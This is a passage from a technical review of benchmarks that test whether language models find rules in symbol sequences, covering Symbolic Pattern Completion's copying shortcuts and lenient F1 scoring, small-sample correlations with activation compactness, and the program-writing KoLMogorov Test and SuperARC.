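The estimate depends on the block lengths and especially on the bracket rule. In a single deep nest, such as (((] with the remaining closing brackets as the answer, nothing repeats in the required way, so the program fails. If all the bracket items were like this, its score would drop to about 80, though it would still get nearly full marks on the other rules.

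Language models can copy in this way. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the best-known mechanism, in which two attention layers together find an earlier run of tokens similar to the latest one and repeat the token that followed it. A model that copies well should therefore score high on Symbolic Pattern Completion, whether or not it can also find rules.

The few items that a model cannot answer by copying use only four steps and ten starting digits, so they come from just 40 sequences, half of which count up or down. A model may well know these sequences from its training data. It is unlikely to have seen the many other items, but it can answer those by copying.

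The random lengths weaken the shortcut of continuing a sequence by repeating it from the start. With lengths from 8 to 24, this shortcut works at 9 of the 17 lengths for an alternation, at 5 for a mirrored block of four letters, and at 2 for an increment that runs through all ten digits.

### A score that ignores order

To mark an answer, Chakraborty and colleagues use a character-level F1 score and average it over the items. The score counts how many characters the two strings have in common, wherever they stand. If c is that number, m the length of the model's answer and n the length of the correct one, then

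F1 = 2c / (m + n)

A repeated character counts as often as it appears in both strings. The score is 1 when the two strings contain exactly the same characters and 0 when they share none.

The best-known use of F1 for marking short answers is in *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and reports F1 alongside exact match, the share of answers identical to an accepted one. F1's leniency is well justified there, because one person may answer "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". This pair scores zero on exact match but two thirds on F1. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and the gap came mostly from such optional phrases.

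Completing a symbol sequence is mostly a matter of getting the order right. After DYDYDYDYDYDY, for example, the next symbols will clearly be Ds and Ys, so only their order has to be worked out. The table shows how the two scores treat some possible mistakes.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Mistake | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYDY | YDYD | Starts with the wrong letter | 1.00 | 0 |
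| DYD | YDY | Starts with the wrong letter | 0.67 | 0 |
| DYD | DDY | Does not alternate | 1.00 | 0 |
| DYD | DYDY | One symbol too many | 0.86 | 0 |
| DYD | DY | One symbol too few | 0.80 | 0 |
| 703 | 307 | Right digits in reverse order | 1.00 | 0 |
| 703 | 567 | Counts up in ones from the last digit | 0.33 | 0 |

A model that always started an alternation with the wrong letter would get full marks for continuations of two or four symbols and two thirds for continuations of three. If the three lengths were equally common, it would average 0.89 without a single correct answer. Other rules also give full marks to a continuation that starts at the wrong point in the block, whenever the continuation covers a whole number of blocks. For example, when k is 4, any four consecutive symbols of TOOTTOOT earn full marks because they include two Ts and two Os.

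The scoring also ranks these mistakes in the wrong order for a test of abstraction. When the correct answer is DYD, it deducts marks for DYDY, which shows that the model found the pattern and miscounted, but not for DDY, which shows that the model lost the pattern.

Guessing also scores well on alternations. A program that chose D or Y at random for each symbol would average 0.75 with two or three symbols to complete, and 0.81 with four. Its exact-match rate would be 25% with two symbols, 12.5% with three and 6% with four. Three random digits in place of 703, however, would average only 0.27. A low average over all the rules can therefore combine scores that mean different things, since an F1 of 0.75 would be an achievement on the increments but no better than guessing on the alternations.

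Chakraborty and colleagues expect models with diffuse internal activations to "overfit the surface form" of a sequence and miss the rule behind it. An answer with the right symbols in the wrong order is a good example of this failure, and the one the F1 score is least able to detect. The paper reports F1 scores for the task, and exact match appears only in its code repository.

Exact match would fix the problem with order, but it would give zero both to DYDY, which has one symbol too many, and to an answer with none of the right symbols. A designer could instead compare only the first k symbols with the correct answer and report separately how often models write too many or too few. DYDY would then count as a correct continuation of the wrong length, and YDYD as a wrong continuation.

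### Items that separate rule use from copying

A stricter score would not change the copying program's result, because its answers are exactly right. Changing that result would require items for which copying and using the rule give different answers.

One change is to show less than a full cycle. This is impossible for alternation and plain repetition, because a solver can't know the block without seeing all of it. It works well for mirroring. After KRBVNNVB, the rule gives RK, but the only earlier B was followed by VN, so copying what followed it gives the wrong answer. It also works for increments, which could use the 26 letters instead of the ten digits. Starting at D and moving forward five letters each time gives DINSXCHM, and the next three letters are RWB. With 12 of the 25 possible steps, no letter recurs within the first 26, so copying fails at every length the generator uses. There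 would be 312 such sequences instead of 40, which is still not many.

New symbols reduce the chance that a model remembers the item, but they don't rule out copying, since a copying program handles unfamiliar symbols as easily as familiar ones. They are more useful when the prompt is built so that copying the nearest example gives a recognisable wrong answer.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test on this principle, which also uses combinations that the model has not seen. Each prompt defines four word endings. In one example, "small" is -il, "big" is -or, "one" is -um and "many" is -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words:

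- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
- big one zud = zud-or-um

The model has to complete "big many wug". Under the definitions, the correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending from the most similar example, "big one zud", would wrongly answer "wug-or-um". The words, the endings and their meanings change with every prompt, so a model cannot learn the answers in advance.

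For each prompt, Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to these two answers. Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B gave more probability to the copied answer, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave more to the answer that follows from the definitions. Removing the closest example from the prompt made the copied answer less likely, but removing unrelated lines had little effect. This supports the reading that the models were copying from that example and did not simply favour certain endings.

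The comparison covers only these two answers, so a model can rank the correct form above the copied one and still be unable to write it. The team tracked this in OLMo-2-7B, which has publicly available versions from throughout its training. Its accuracy in choosing among all four combinations rose above chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, but it could write the missing form without a list of candidates only after about 3.6 trillion. The models tested are also open ones, well behind the best current systems, and the share that copies may be quite different among the newest.

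They also trained the small model SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer, until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the correct form, so it lacked the ability to combine the definitions, and copying had not been hiding it. Similarly, a model that gets a high score on Symbolic Pattern Completion by copying may or may not be able to find rules, and we can't tell which from its score.

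Symbolic Pattern Completion could adopt the idea of unseen combinations without made-up words. Its demonstrations could show mirroring and increments separately, and the question could combine them:

ABBABCCBCDDC → DEED

Each mirrored block of four letters moves one place along the alphabet. The answer contains an E, which has not appeared before, so no copying program can produce it. A program that copied from the most recent C would write DDCD. DDCD would still get half marks under F1, so the new items would also need stricter scoring.

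Other designers have partly separated copying from the rest of their tests. *CogScale* has a duplicated-sequence task and a separate pattern task, which hides symbols in a sequence with a repeating block. The block grows from 4 to 10 symbols as the difficulty increases. A model can still often fill a gap in the pattern task by copying the symbol from the same position in another repetition of the block.

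A direct check is to run a copying program on the same items and publish its score next to the models' scores. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) includes baselines that search the prompt for an earlier match to the last few symbols and repeat what usually followed. Their predictions can depend on how many symbols they match. In TOOTTOOT, matching only the final T wrongly predicts O, which followed two of the three earlier Ts. Matching the final two symbols, OT, correctly predicts T, which followed the only earlier OT.

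A generator could also apply such a baseline while it runs, discarding each item the copying program solves and drawing another until it has 100. With the current five rules and short repeating blocks, only increment sequences of 8, 9 or 10 digits, with steps of 1, 3, 7 or 9, would remain. All 100 items would then test a single rule and come from only 120 possible sequences.

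## Symbolic Pattern Completion: what eight models' scores showed

Chakraborty and colleagues built Symbolic Pattern Completion (SPC) to test their hypothesis that language models with more compact internal activations, meaning activations that vary in few directions, are better at finding a rule and continuing a sequence. Among the eight models they tested, those with more compact activations scored higher. However, the sample is small, and a high SPC score requires little more than accurate copying.

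### Two measures of compactness

A language model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. The activations vary in only one direction if the points for many tokens lie along a line, and equally in all directions if the points form a round cloud.

To measure this, Chakraborty and colleagues took the activations from a model's last layer and calculated their variance along each of K perpendicular directions. K is the number of dimensions or the number of tokens, whichever is smaller. The variances, λ₁ to λ_K, are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. The participation ratio (PR) is

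PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (K × (λ₁² + … + λ_K²))

The effective rank (ER) uses each direction's share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_K):

ER = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)) / K

Both measures equal 1 when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1/K when it all lies in one direction. Multiplying either one by K gives a rough count of the directions in use. The table gives these counts for four invented cases with K = 4.

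| Share of variance in each direction (%) | PR × 4 | ER × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two measures can rank models differently. The 70-10-10-10 case is slightly more compact than an even split between two directions by participation ratio, but clearly less compact by effective rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to the variety of models' answers, explains that effective rank is more sensitive to the many small variances at the end of the list.

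PR and ER describe how compact a model's activations are, not how far a sequence can be compressed. DYDYDYDYDYDY can be shortened to "DY, six times" whichever model reads it. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated both measures on 100 texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers in ordinary English, rather than on symbol sequences. They took the highest value of each measure over openings of 20 to 150 tokens.

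The hypothesis is that a model which represents everyday text compactly will also tend to find the short rule behind a sequence. This does not follow from the formulas. A model whose activations varied only with a token's position in the text would be as compact as possible, but it could not distinguish a D from a Y. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for such cases when they warn that a very low participation ratio "risks collapse".

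### The experiment and its results

All eight are open models trained to follow instructions. Five are versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The others are LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. They could write at most eight tokens, which left no room to work through a sequence before answering.

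Qwen-7B reached an average F1 of 0.842. In a later run, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.844, a gain worth a fifth of one item on a 100-item test. (The paper is inconsistent about the ranking. One passage puts Mistral-7B first on SPC and another puts Qwen-7B first.)

These scores are low. The previous section's copying program would get about 80 to 99 items right on this test, depending on the bracket sequences. The best models may therefore have done worse than a program with none of the rules built in, and some of the differences between models may come from copying or counting mistakes. Chakraborty and colleagues read the answers and found that models repeated the last symbol, defaulted to the most common one, or applied the right rule from the wrong starting point.

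The next table shows how the F1 scores correlated with the two measures of compactness. A negative correlation means that more compact models scored higher. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if F1 score and compactness were unrelated.

| Measurement | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | −0.79 (p = 0.02) | −0.71 (p = 0.047) |
| After allowing for model size | −0.90 (p = 0.003) | −0.82 (p = 0.013) |
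| Activations from 100-token openings only | −0.69 (p = 0.058) | −0.76 (p = 0.028) |

The size-adjusted correlations are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Larger models generally do better on SPC, so size alone could have produced the main result, but adjusting for parameter count strengthened the relationship. The p-values for these correlations are somewhat too low, because they match a calculation that ignores the degree of freedom used to estimate the effect of size. Correcting for this raises them to about 0.006 for the participation ratio and 0.024 for effective rank.

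### How much eight models can show

Correlations estimated from eight models are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.79 runs from −0.96 to −0.19, and the interval for −0.71 runs from −0.94 to −0.01. When the activations come only from 100-token openings, the correlation for effective rank is still significant at the 0.05 level, but the correlation for the participation ratio is not.

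Chakraborty and colleagues compared three internal measures with scores on two new tasks, SPC and a test of ambiguous sentences, but did not correct for multiple comparisons. The third measure was the model's lowest average uncertainty about the next token. For six comparisons, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Neither of the main correlations with SPC meets that threshold, but the size-adjusted correlation with the participation ratio does (p = 0.006).

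They also contrast SPC with three established benchmarks, whose correlations with the internal measures ranged from −0.75 to −0.32 and were mostly not significant. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because with eight models a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant, and a tiny difference can determine whether it is. The strongest benchmark correlation, −0.75, lies between the two main results for SPC.

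The eight models are also not fully independent, because five belong to one family, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that models from the same family often have similar internal profiles. If Qwen's developers happened to use training methods that produce compact activations and also included more text with regular patterns, compactness would correlate with scores even if it did nothing to help a model find rules. Adjusting for model size would not remove that correlation.

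Chakraborty and colleagues put the same ten test items in every prompt as demonstrations. They do not report excluding these items from the scoring, and they describe the results as averages over the whole dataset. If they scored them, a model could copy those ten answers from the prompt.

This would have changed the top score very little. Even if Qwen-7B had answered all ten correctly in this way, its average on the other 90 items would still be 0.824. A weaker model could have gained more. If its overall score were 0.50, its average on the other items could be as low as 0.44. Rescoring the saved answers without the ten demonstrations would show how much each score changes.

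### Checks on other tasks and other models

Chakraborty and colleagues recognised that a test built around their own measures might agree with those measures because of how it was built. They therefore looked for the same relationship on Dyck languages, an established task in which the model has to close all the open brackets in a sequence. For example, the correct answer after `([{` is `}])`. The closing brackets come in the reverse order of the opening ones, so repeating an earlier part of the sequence usually doesn't help.

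The models completed 120 of these items, with five demonstrations in each prompt. Effective rank correlated with their F1 scores at −0.69 (p = 0.058), in the expected direction but not significant. Adjusting for model size weakened the correlation to −0.55 (p = 0.16). Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate this result from a general effect of scale.

On SPC, the same adjustment had strengthened the correlation. The sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also arise if models with more compact activations were better at copying, which solves most SPC items but few Dyck items. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

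The compactness measurements themselves are fairly reliable. A few dimensions of a model's activations often vary far more than the rest and could dominate both measures. In these models, the five most variable dimensions accounted for about 19% of the variance on average, but limiting their extreme values left the order of the models unchanged. The order by effective rank was also similar on two other collections of text, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. Using the mean or median over the openings instead of the maximum made little difference, but using the minimum changed the order by effective rank substantially, giving a rank correlation of −0.31 with the original.

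Dividing by K can also change the order of the models. *When Less is More* (2026) measured effective rank in models that condense a long text into a few vectors. The undivided value rose from 1,033 for Qwen3-1.7B to 1,169 for Qwen3-32B, while the value divided by the number of dimensions fell from 0.50 to 0.23, so the larger model is less compact by the undivided measure but more compact by the divided one. Dividing makes sense if compactness means using a small share of the available space, but the hypothesis about finding rules includes no reason why the share should matter more than the number of directions.

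Research on other models gives mixed support. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed models with up to 12 billion parameters through training. They found a phase in which the activations spread into many more directions, which coincided with the peak in memorisation of short runs of words. This fits the idea that diffuse activations go with surface patterns, although it concerns stages of training rather than differences between finished models.

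Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found the opposite tendency. They trained 108 small models, varying size, amount of training data and training settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. Models with a higher effective rank usually predicted text better, but there were many exceptions. Training settings such as batch size (the amount of text per training step) strongly affected effective rank but had no consistent effect on performance.

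When Kulkarni and colleagues extended the analysis to last-layer activations, no measure reliably predicted performance either. Their largest model had only 75 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from activations, and none of their models was tested on SPC. The study therefore does not refute the SPC result, but it shows how training choices can produce a correlation between compactness and performance without one causing the other. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their findings as associations and suggest intervening on the activations in future work. Other researchers have done this with ABA and ABB sequences.

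### Predicting performance on realistic tasks

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest choosing models with a low participation ratio for work that involves recognising patterns or manipulating symbols. They report no correlation between SPC scores and performance on realistic work of this kind. The best evidence on whether generated tests predict realistic performance comes from research on processing very long texts.

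Developers often test this ability with a "needle in a haystack" task, in which a program hides a sentence in a long collection of unrelated essays and the model has to retrieve it. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared such synthetic tasks with more realistic ones, including summarising legal documents, answering questions about novels and citing sources. For 35 models reading about 130,000 tokens, they calculated how similarly each pair of tasks ranked the models. No synthetic task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the realistic ones.

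The main problem with the needle task was that most models scored close to 100% or close to zero, so it did little to distinguish them. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o both scored 100% at the longest length, but they scored 2.9 and 44.3 on answering with citations. A harder version with several misleading needles separated the models' scores more and better predicted performance on realistic tasks. Yen and colleagues also found that some realistic tasks correlated poorly with each other, so part of the problem is that "long-text ability" covers several skills.

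Later studies partly repeat and partly revise this finding. *CoPE* (2026) compares methods for extending the length of text a model can handle. It reports near-perfect scores for every method on both the simple needle task and the version with misleading needles, at lengths up to 64,000 tokens, but considerable differences between the methods on realistic tasks.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, reached a more favourable result with 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that differed only in small design choices. Scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks, correlated closely with scores on HELMET, although the two tests are not fully independent because HELMET includes some RULER tasks. RULER scores ranged from 44.7 to 67.7, so no model was near the top of the scale. The models' average score on 16 standard short-text benchmarks, measured before they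 learned to handle long texts, explained only 17% of the variation in their later HELMET scores.

In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed synthetic tests for five skills, such as finding a fact, ignoring similar but wrong facts, and combining facts from several documents. Across 11 open models, scores on their needle test had a rank correlation of 0.95 with average scores on three realistic benchmarks. Their test was also much harder than the original needle test, with scores from about 5% to 74%. The models ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues did not adjust for size, so general ability may account for much of the correlation.

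They obtained a correlation of only 0.17 for Oolong-synth. According to *Oolong* (2025), this test joins many short texts from existing datasets into one long input and asks questions about the whole collection. The paper rates these questions as more realistic than RULER's, so looking realistic does not guarantee that a test will predict well. With only 11 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

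Synthetic tests vary in how well they predict realistic performance, as two studies that don't involve long texts show. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can find mismatches between a scientific paper and its code. Models' detection rates for artificially inserted and real mismatches had a correlation of 0.94. The two kinds of mismatch require nearly the same work to find. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025), researchers trained models on generated problems about networks of connected points. Performance on those problems then correlated at −0.336 with performance on realistic tasks. A generated test may stop predicting realistic performance well once developers train models on similar items.

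SPC lacks the features that made the better synthetic tests predictive. Its items do not closely resemble a realistic task, and the near-tie between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models suggests that the test may not separate stronger models well. A model's ability to continue patterns like DYDYDY could still predict something useful, but that would need to be measured.

### Current frontier models

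Chakraborty and colleagues did not test any frontier models, and there appear to be no published SPC scores for them. Their measures of compactness require access to a model's activations, which outsiders do not have for closed models, but anyone could give the 100 sequences to a closed model through its ordinary interface.

Current frontier models would probably solve nearly all of these tasks, at least when they are allowed to reason or write code. That would leave the compactness hypothesis untested, because if every model scores close to 100%, the scores can't show whether the more compact models do better.

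## The KoLMogorov Test and SuperARC: asking for the program behind a sequence

A correct continuation of a sequence does not reveal which rule the solver used. Two recent tests, the KoLMogorov Test and SuperARC, therefore require the rule itself, usually as a short program that outputs the whole sequence. The examiner runs the program and compares its output with the original, so a lucky guess at the next few symbols gets no credit. Any program that reproduces the sequence is acceptable, so the designer doesn't have to defend one continuation as the correct one.

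A model can predict well without having found the program. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) illustrate this with 48 binary sequences that follow simple rules. They compared a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, with a statistical method that predicts each bit from up to eight bits before it. The statistical method predicted the next bits considerably better but was no better at recovering the exact rule. The Transformer had only two layers, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

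Asking for a program creates a new loophole, because a program can be correct without containing a rule. The Python program print("DYDYDYDYDYDY") writes out the whole sequence in 21 characters, while print("DY"*6) produces the same output by repetition in 13. Both tests therefore score how compact a program is as well as whether it is correct.

When a sequence is short, program length is a poor guide to whether a solver has found the rule. The program print("7036925814") has 19 characters, while a plain Python program that starts at 7 and keeps adding 3 modulo ten takes more than 40. Even a solver that knows the rule therefore compresses the sequence better by printing it. Extending the sequence to a thousand digits adds only two characters to the program with the rule but 990 to the printing program.

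### How the KoLMogorov Test makes its sequences

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark named after Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. Each sequence is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, the values one byte can take. The prompt contains the sequence and an instruction to write the shortest possible Python program that reproduces it.

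Some of the sequences come from real data: speech recordings in three different encodings, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Most of these have 128 numbers, and nobody knows the shortest program for any of them. The synthetic sequences come from a generator that first writes a program and then runs it, so at least one program is known for each. The generator uses a small language of its own and works in three steps:

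1. Draw one to five starting pieces. A piece can be a run of increasing numbers, one number repeated, or a list of 5 to 25 random numbers.
2. Change some of the pieces, for example by reversing them, replacing one number with another, adding a constant or keeping only the even numbers.
3. Join the pieces end to end or interleave them until they form one sequence.

If two programs produce the same sequence, the generator keeps the shorter one. A program's length in this language is the number of bits needed to specify it. Each line needs a few bits to identify the operation, plus the bits for its inputs. The table shows this calculation for one of the paper's examples, a sequence of 74 numbers.

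| Part of the sequence | How many numbers | Bits to store them as they are | What the program line does | Bits for the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152, 89, 99, …, 13 | 22 | 176 | Lists all 22 numbers | 181 |
| 110, 113, 116, …, 173 | 22 | 176 | Counts from 110 to 173 in threes | 24 |
| 156, 157, 158, …, 163 | 8 | 64 | Counts from 156 to 163 | 21 |
| 182, 187, 192, …, 252 | 15 | 120 | Counts from 182 to 252 in fives | 24 |
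| 104, 204, 242, …, 35 | 7 | 56 | Reuses seven numbers from the first part | 23 |
| | | | Joins the five parts | 47 |
| Total | 74 | 592 | | 320 |

Most of the saving comes from the three counting runs, which shrink from 360 bits to 69. The first part has no pattern, so its line takes slightly more bits than the numbers themselves.

Gzip, a common file compressor that mainly looks for repeated stretches, makes this sequence longer. A language model can compress it to 416 bits without writing a program, by using a code that takes few bits for numbers the model predicts with confidence. The final 35 takes only 0.04 bits because it continues a repeat of an earlier stretch, which the model predicts well. But the number 156, where a new run begins, takes 11 bits, more than the 8 needed to store it directly. Decompression also requires the same language model, while a program needs only an interpreter.

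### How the KoLMogorov Test scores a program

Accuracy is the share of programs that reproduce their sequence exactly. The compression rate also takes length into account:

compression rate = (1 + bits for the program) / (bits for the sequence)

A lower rate is better. If the program is wrong, the sequence itself is stored instead, which gives a rate of about 1. The extra bit records whether the program or the sequence is stored. For the example above, the rate is (1 + 320)/592, or about 0.54.

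A third measure divides the length of the correct programs by the length of the same sequences after gzip compression, so values below 1 mean that the programs are shorter. Yoran and colleagues measure programs in the generator's language by the bit count from the table, and Python programs by their length after gzip compression.

*The KoLMogorov Test* argues that nobody can game its compression metric. This is clearly true of correctness, since a program either outputs the sequence or does not, but program length is harder to define. On the test's public leaderboard, participants may supply their own decoder with a library of helper functions. The leaderboard reports compression rates with and without the decoder, but its rules treat extra code below 100 kilobytes as negligible if it does not grow with the data. The smaller datasets are one megabyte each, so this allowance is about a tenth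 of their size.

### What the models wrote

The next table gives the main results from 2025. The two SeqCoder models are small, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Yoran and colleagues trained them on the generator's output.

| Model | Correct on natural sequences (average of five kinds) | Correct on synthetic sequences | Length of correct synthetic programs (gzip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 22% | 33.3% | 2.18 |
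| GPT-4o | 59% | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-1.5B | Below 0.1% | 84.5% | 0.57 |
| SeqCoder-8B | Below 0.1% | 92.5% | 0.56 |

Llama-3.1-405B therefore failed on about 78% of the natural sequences and two thirds of the synthetic ones. GPT-4o failed on about 40% and 55%. (The paper's introduction gives 45% for the last figure, but that is roughly the share GPT-4o got right.)

The natural-data results overstate what the two general models could do, because accuracy there mostly measured how carefully they copied the input. Yoran and colleagues read 25 correct programs per model for each kind of data and found that more than 95% of those for natural data just wrote out the input, often in several pieces that the program then joined. A model that always printed the sequence would have scored 100%.

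Only 20% of the correct programs for synthetic sequences were of this kind. If the samples are representative, GPT-4o found and used a pattern in about 36% of the synthetic sequences and Llama-3.1-405B in about 27%. Even so, their programs were on average longer than the gzipped sequences, partly because gzip is not designed for short Python programs.

Most errors came from misusing an operation, such as repeating a value the wrong number of times. A model can recognise that a value repeats and still fail because it miscounts. In more than 30% of the errors, the model made a mistake while trying to write out the input in pieces.

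OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did only slightly better than GPT-4o on synthetic sequences, scoring 47.0% on a smaller sample. When its programs ran, they were correct more often than GPT-4o's (66% against 48%), but 29% of all its programs crashed or exceeded the five-second time limit, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. Each model had to write its program without running it first.

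These failure rates are for models from 2024. Current models write much better code, and many can run a program and correct it before they answer. In June 2026 the leaderboard still listed only gzip and models from the original paper.

### Trained on a million programs

Yoran and colleagues trained the SeqCoder models on up to a million generated programs and the sequences they produce. The models' high scores on synthetic test sequences cannot come from recall of those sequences, because the team had excluded them from the training data.

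SeqCoder-8B achieved a compression rate of 0.38 on the synthetic data, compared with 0.45 for the method based on a language model's predictions and 0.59 for gzip, which compressed the whole megabyte at once. The comparison favours SeqCoder because it writes programs in the generator's own language, and they are stored using an encoding designed for that language. When the team compressed SeqCoder-1.5B's programs with gzip instead, the rate was 0.59, no better than using gzip on the sequences directly. The programs were more than five times as long as the sequences when stored as plain text. As with the C-test, whether a rule counts as short depends on the language it is written in.

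On natural sequences of 128 numbers, neither SeqCoder model got more than about one in a thousand right. The generator's limits explain some of this failure. It joins at most five random lists of at most 25 numbers, so it can produce at most 125 patternless numbers. A natural sequence with little regularity may need a program that writes out all 128 numbers, and SeqCoder was never trained on one.

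Most of the programs went wrong long before they reached the limit, so the limit does not fully explain the failures. Even with a million training examples, 89% of SeqCoder-1.5B's programs for one of the speech encodings had an error in the first 16 numbers. A version trained on 10,000 examples reproduced 27% of the speech sequences that were 16 numbers long, but when the sequences had 128 numbers, more than 99% of its programs had an error in the first 16. The longer input evidently made the model worse even at the opening numbers, which it could sometimes reproduce when given them alone.

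Shorter sequences narrowed the gap between synthetic and real data. On sequences of 64 numbers, SeqCoder-1.5B was right for 86.6% of the synthetic sequences but only 6.5% of the speech sequences. Feeding the result of each program line back to the model raised the speech score by about two percentage points and lowered the synthetic score.

SeqCoder had learned to break down new sequences from one generator, which takes more than memorisation, but this skill was of little use on sequences from elsewhere. This is an extreme case of what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. Real speech is also an awkward test of rule-finding, because a noisy recording may have no exact rule much shorter than itself. Regular sequences from a different generator would be a fairer test, and failure on speech does not show that SeqCoder would fail on those.

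Yoran and colleagues argue that memorisation is infeasible because a model is unlikely to have seen many relevant pairs of programs and sequences during its general training. In a footnote, they add that models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning "could very well end up using memorization". How well a generator protects against memorisation therefore depends on whether developers have trained on its output or something similar.

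### SuperARC and its estimate of complexity

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) makes a much larger claim, presenting its test as one for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The test is based on abstraction, which the paper equates with compression, and on prediction.

In one of the study's experiments, three specialised forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. Some of these were "climbers", sequences such as 01010101 that are unusually simple for their length. The best model, Lag-Llama, was right on 70% of the climbers, while the other two were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

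In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote programs for integer sequences in seven programming languages. Most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence. Mathematica programs were an exception at the middle difficulty level, because Mathematica has built-in commands for many well-known sequences.

In the main test, SuperARC-seq, a model must give a formula that reproduces a short sequence. The test has 100 binary sequences and 90 integer sequences. To score the answers, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate the algorithmic complexity of both the sequence and the formula, in two stages.

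The first stage, the coding theorem method, runs a very large number of tiny programs and records how often each short string appears as output. Strings that many programs produce count as simple. If one program in 1,024 outputs a string, the string's estimated complexity is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. This only works for very short strings, since longer ones appear too rarely.

The second stage, the block decomposition method, divides a longer string into short blocks. It adds up the complexities of the different blocks, plus a small charge for repeats:

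complexity of the string = sum over the different blocks of (complexity of the block + log₂ of the number of times it occurs)

A 10-bit block that occurs eight times adds 10 + 3 = 13 bits, not 80. The team acknowledges that the estimate depends on block size and can miss patterns that cross block boundaries.

### How SuperARC scores an answer

The scoring divides answers into four types. For the sequence 001001001, they could look like this:

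| Type | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | "Write a 1 in every third place and 0 elsewhere" | 1 |
| Positions (the paper's term is "ordinal") | "The 1s are in places 3, 6 and 9" | 1/10 |
| Print | "001001001" | 1/100 |
| Incorrect | Anything that gives a different sequence | 0 |

The overall score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are formulas, positions and prints. Each δ measures how well the answers of that type compress the sequences. For a single answer it is

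δ = tanh(complexity of the sequence / complexity of the answer)

Both complexities are scaled to allow for length. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and an answer exactly as complex as the sequence gets tanh(1), or about 0.76. Each type's δ is the harmonic mean over its answers. A model that prints every sequence therefore scores about 0.76/100, or 0.008.

The table shows some of the results for binary sequences, which the team uses for its main ranking.

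| System | Formulas | Positions | Prints | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude-3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude-4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

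Fifteen of the 28 language models in the full ranking scored zero. Only two models gave any correct formulas: Claude-3.5 for six sequences and Llama-4-Scout for one.

Models did much better on the integer sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised links between familiar sequences and their formulas, so they exclude the integer sequences from the main ranking. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers, but the integer sequences may also have had clearer patterns. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, but a test on unfamiliar integer sequences with equally simple rules would.

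### Did newer models get worse?

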